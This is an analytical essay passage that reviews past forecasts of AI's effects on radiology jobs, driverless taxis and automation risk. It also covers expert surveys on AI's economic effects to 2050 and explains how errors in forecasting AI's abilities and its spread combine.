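The calculation is sensitive to the 36% figure for the share of time radiologists spend reading scans. A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little else. If reading takes 90% of their time, halving the time per scan would mean that 82% more scans are needed to keep them all employed.

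Other jobs are less protected from AI. Hinton expects it to replace call-centre workers, because he thinks people will not complain much more when complaining gets easier. Mousa notes that machines already make 94% of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

Forecasts that the number of radiologists will grow could also be wrong. In *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, Christensen, Parikh and colleagues (2025) project 26% to 40% more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023, based on the number of trainees and the rate at which radiologists leave the profession. The projection does not include any effect AI might have on hiring over those 32 years.

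### Driverless cars

Car and technology companies have often given dates for driverless taxis:

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Its driverless cars carry passengers commercially in 2021 | Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020; Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 and started a small service in 2025 |
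| Waymo, February 2026 | More than a million paid rides a week in the US by the end of 2026 | More than 500,000 a week during 2026 |

Ford's date was about right for the technology but wrong for the company. The forecasts of scale expected faster growth than has occurred. Waymo's co-chief executive made the company's forecast in a television interview (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo's weekly rides grew from about 50,000 in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that they then doubled to 500,000. If they doubled again at the same pace, Waymo would reach a million in early 2027. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) still gave the figure as "more than 500,000" in December, so the forecast will probably miss by at least a few months.

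Average safety is no longer the main obstacle for driverless cars, but rare failures still matter to regulators. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million driverless miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction zone. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

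Cost is another obstacle. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from the state regulator's data that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California from July to September had no passenger, up from 41.1% the previous quarter. Staff also helped cars remotely about four times per 100 rides.

The next test of this kind is due in 2030. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by then.

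### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments and on official descriptions of the skills each job needs, and used the model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They classed occupations above 70% as high risk.

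Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper "The Future of Employment" estimated which jobs computers could technically do. Many people read it as a forecast that nearly half of jobs would disappear, but American employment grew by about 20 million between 2013 and 2025. Employment figures cannot show whether the estimates were right, because they left out wages, regulation and new jobs.

Automation risk is better estimated from workers' tasks than from their occupations, because people with the same job title do different things, and most do some tasks that are hard to automate. In a 2016 OECD paper, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used surveys of what individual workers do and estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk. The occupation-based estimate is about five times as high, mostly because it treats each occupation as one unit.

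Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs has also held up better for some jobs than for others. They gave taxi drivers an 89% chance of automation, which fits Waymo's progress since then. They gave writers and developers of application software about 4% each because they thought creative work would be a lasting obstacle, but writing and coding were among the first things language models learned to do.

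### Too slow on abilities, too fast on effects?

These cases suggest that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon it will change the economy. Todd's scorecard fits only the first part of this pattern. Most forecasters expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, but most correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

The clearest counterexample is the revenue of AI companies, which forecasters underestimated. Even the *AI 2027* scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

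The use of AI at work appears to be a second, weaker counterexample. Most members of the expert panel expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the measured figure was 5.7%. However, the survey had given them a starting figure of 2%, which the researchers behind that figure later revised to 4.1%. The panel had therefore expected use to double, but it grew by only about 40%. If members had started from 4.1% and still expected a doubling, they would have forecast about 8%, which would have been too high. The measurements are also rough, since the plausible range for the starting figure was 1.6% to 6.6%.

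The pattern is also partly due to which forecasts people remember. The failed forecasts of AI's effects include bold statements by Hinton and Musk, while the failed forecasts of its abilities are mostly medians from surveys and panels. Bold statements about abilities have also predicted progress too early, since Simon and Newell forecast a computer chess champion. A fair test would compare the same people's forecasts of effects and abilities.

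In the past few years, spending on AI has grown faster than forecasters expected, while AI has replaced whole occupations more slowly than the boldest forecasts predicted. Spending can come first because a company can buy AI tools before it has worked out how to change anyone's job.

### What economists and others expect by 2050

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked the same people about both abilities and effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030:

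- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

They then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. The table gives median forecasts of yearly GDP growth after inflation. The probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study.

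| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth 2025–2029, overall | Growth 2025–2029, if rapid | Growth 2045–2049, overall | Growth 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For 2025 to 2029, economists expected growth of 2.0% under slow AI progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. They put the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress at 39%, 47% and 14%. Weighting their growth forecasts by these probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. Most of them therefore expected AI to become much more capable and growth to stay close to its recent average of 2.4%. Their main explanation was that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they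 did with electricity and personal computers.

Economists expected 61% of adults to be working or looking for work at the start of 2030, down from 62.6% in January 2025. By 2050 they expected 58.3%, or 55% if AI progressed rapidly. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall under rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% under rapid progress. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Both views can soon be compared with actual unemployment.

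Karger and colleagues also measured what economists disagree about. For growth to 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given AI scenario accounted for 16% of the total variance in the forecasts, while disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each person's own uncertainty. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

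That result is less reliable for 2050. The scenarios describe AI only in 2030, so two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may picture very different AI twenty years later. The method counts this as disagreement about economics, although it is about what AI will be able to do. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and the researchers think the historical charts they showed may have drawn answers towards past trends.

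The medians also don't show the extreme views. One superforecaster in the study, who writes as Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate the economy would reach about 260 times its original size in twenty years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5%. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), economists at Anthropic, modelled a similar spread for 2030. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in their modest scenario, while growth reaches 15% a year in their extreme one.

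### What the data show so far

American output grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, an ordinary rate. AI already contributes to that growth, mostly through construction and equipment. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom provided roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025. That contribution came from companies buying computers and software, so it is weak evidence of whether AI makes other businesses more productive.

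The evidence on jobs is mixed. According to studies that Karger and colleagues review, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. A similar decline in Denmark was not closely linked to which firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Wages in highly exposed sectors have not fallen, and the overall mix of occupations has changed little.

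The share of adults working or looking for work has fallen faster than economists expected. By mid-2026 it was 61.5%, according to Fortune, the lowest in fifty years outside the Covid-19 pandemic. About two thirds of the fall that economists had forecast for the five years to 2030 happened in a year and a half. Ageing and retirement also lower this figure, and nobody has yet shown how much of the fall AI caused.

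### Two errors in one forecast

When AI affects the economy depends on when it gains an ability and how long that ability takes to spread. For example, a forecaster might expect an ability in 12 years and its effect on jobs 8 years later, for a total of 20. Errors in the two estimates add up if both are too long or both are too short, and offset each other if one is too long and the other too short.

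| Ability arrives after | Effect follows after | Error in ability | Error in spread | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 14 years | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 years | 3 years | +6 | +5 | +11 |
| 20 years | 16 years | −8 | −8 | −16 |

In the top row, the forecaster gets the date exactly right but is wrong about everything that led to it. If the two errors are unrelated, they partly cancel on average, so typical errors of six years in each part combine to about 8.5 years rather than 12.

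Errors about when AI will gain an ability and about the delay before its use tend to cancel when the obstacle to its use ends on a date that doesn't depend on AI progress. If Medicare were to allow AI to interpret scans alone only in 2040, it would make no difference to radiologists' jobs whether AI became good enough in 2028 or 2038, because the earlier date would only mean a longer delay.

Errors in forecasting when AI arrives and how fast it spreads add up when the same cause affects both. Very capable AI might help firms write software, retrain staff and redesign jobs, so an early arrival would also shorten the spread. A forecaster who expected neither would predict the effects far too late. If AI instead remains unreliable, useful systems would arrive late and firms would take longer to trust them, so a forecaster who expected neither delay would predict the effects too early.

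Forecasts of AI's effect on growth multiply several estimates, so their errors multiply too. The gain in productivity is roughly the share of work AI can do, times the share of that work firms hand over, times the saving on each task. If the third figure is correct, a forecaster who puts the first at half its true value and the second at double still gets the right answer. If the first two are both half their true value, the forecast is a quarter of what it should be. Published estimates differ by more than a factor of four. In the literature that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu puts AI's contribution to yearly productivity growth at about 0.07 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put it between 0.5 and 1.3. Over twenty years, Acemoglu's rate would make the economy about 1% larger, and Aghion and Bunel's would make it 10% to 29% larger.

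A one-year forecast of AI's economic effects mostly avoids errors about what AI will be able to do, because the systems that will matter already exist. Forecasters who expected no large effects on employment by 2026 mainly had to be right about how slowly firms change. Over twenty years, forecasters also have to predict what AI systems firms will be adopting.

Karger and colleagues' scenarios let researchers separate errors about AI progress from errors about its economic effects. Once experts agree which of the three scenarios best describes AI in 2030, researchers can score only the growth and employment forecasts that assumed it. Those forecasts may prove accurate even if the forecaster expected a different scenario. Researchers will never be able to score the forecasts for the other two.
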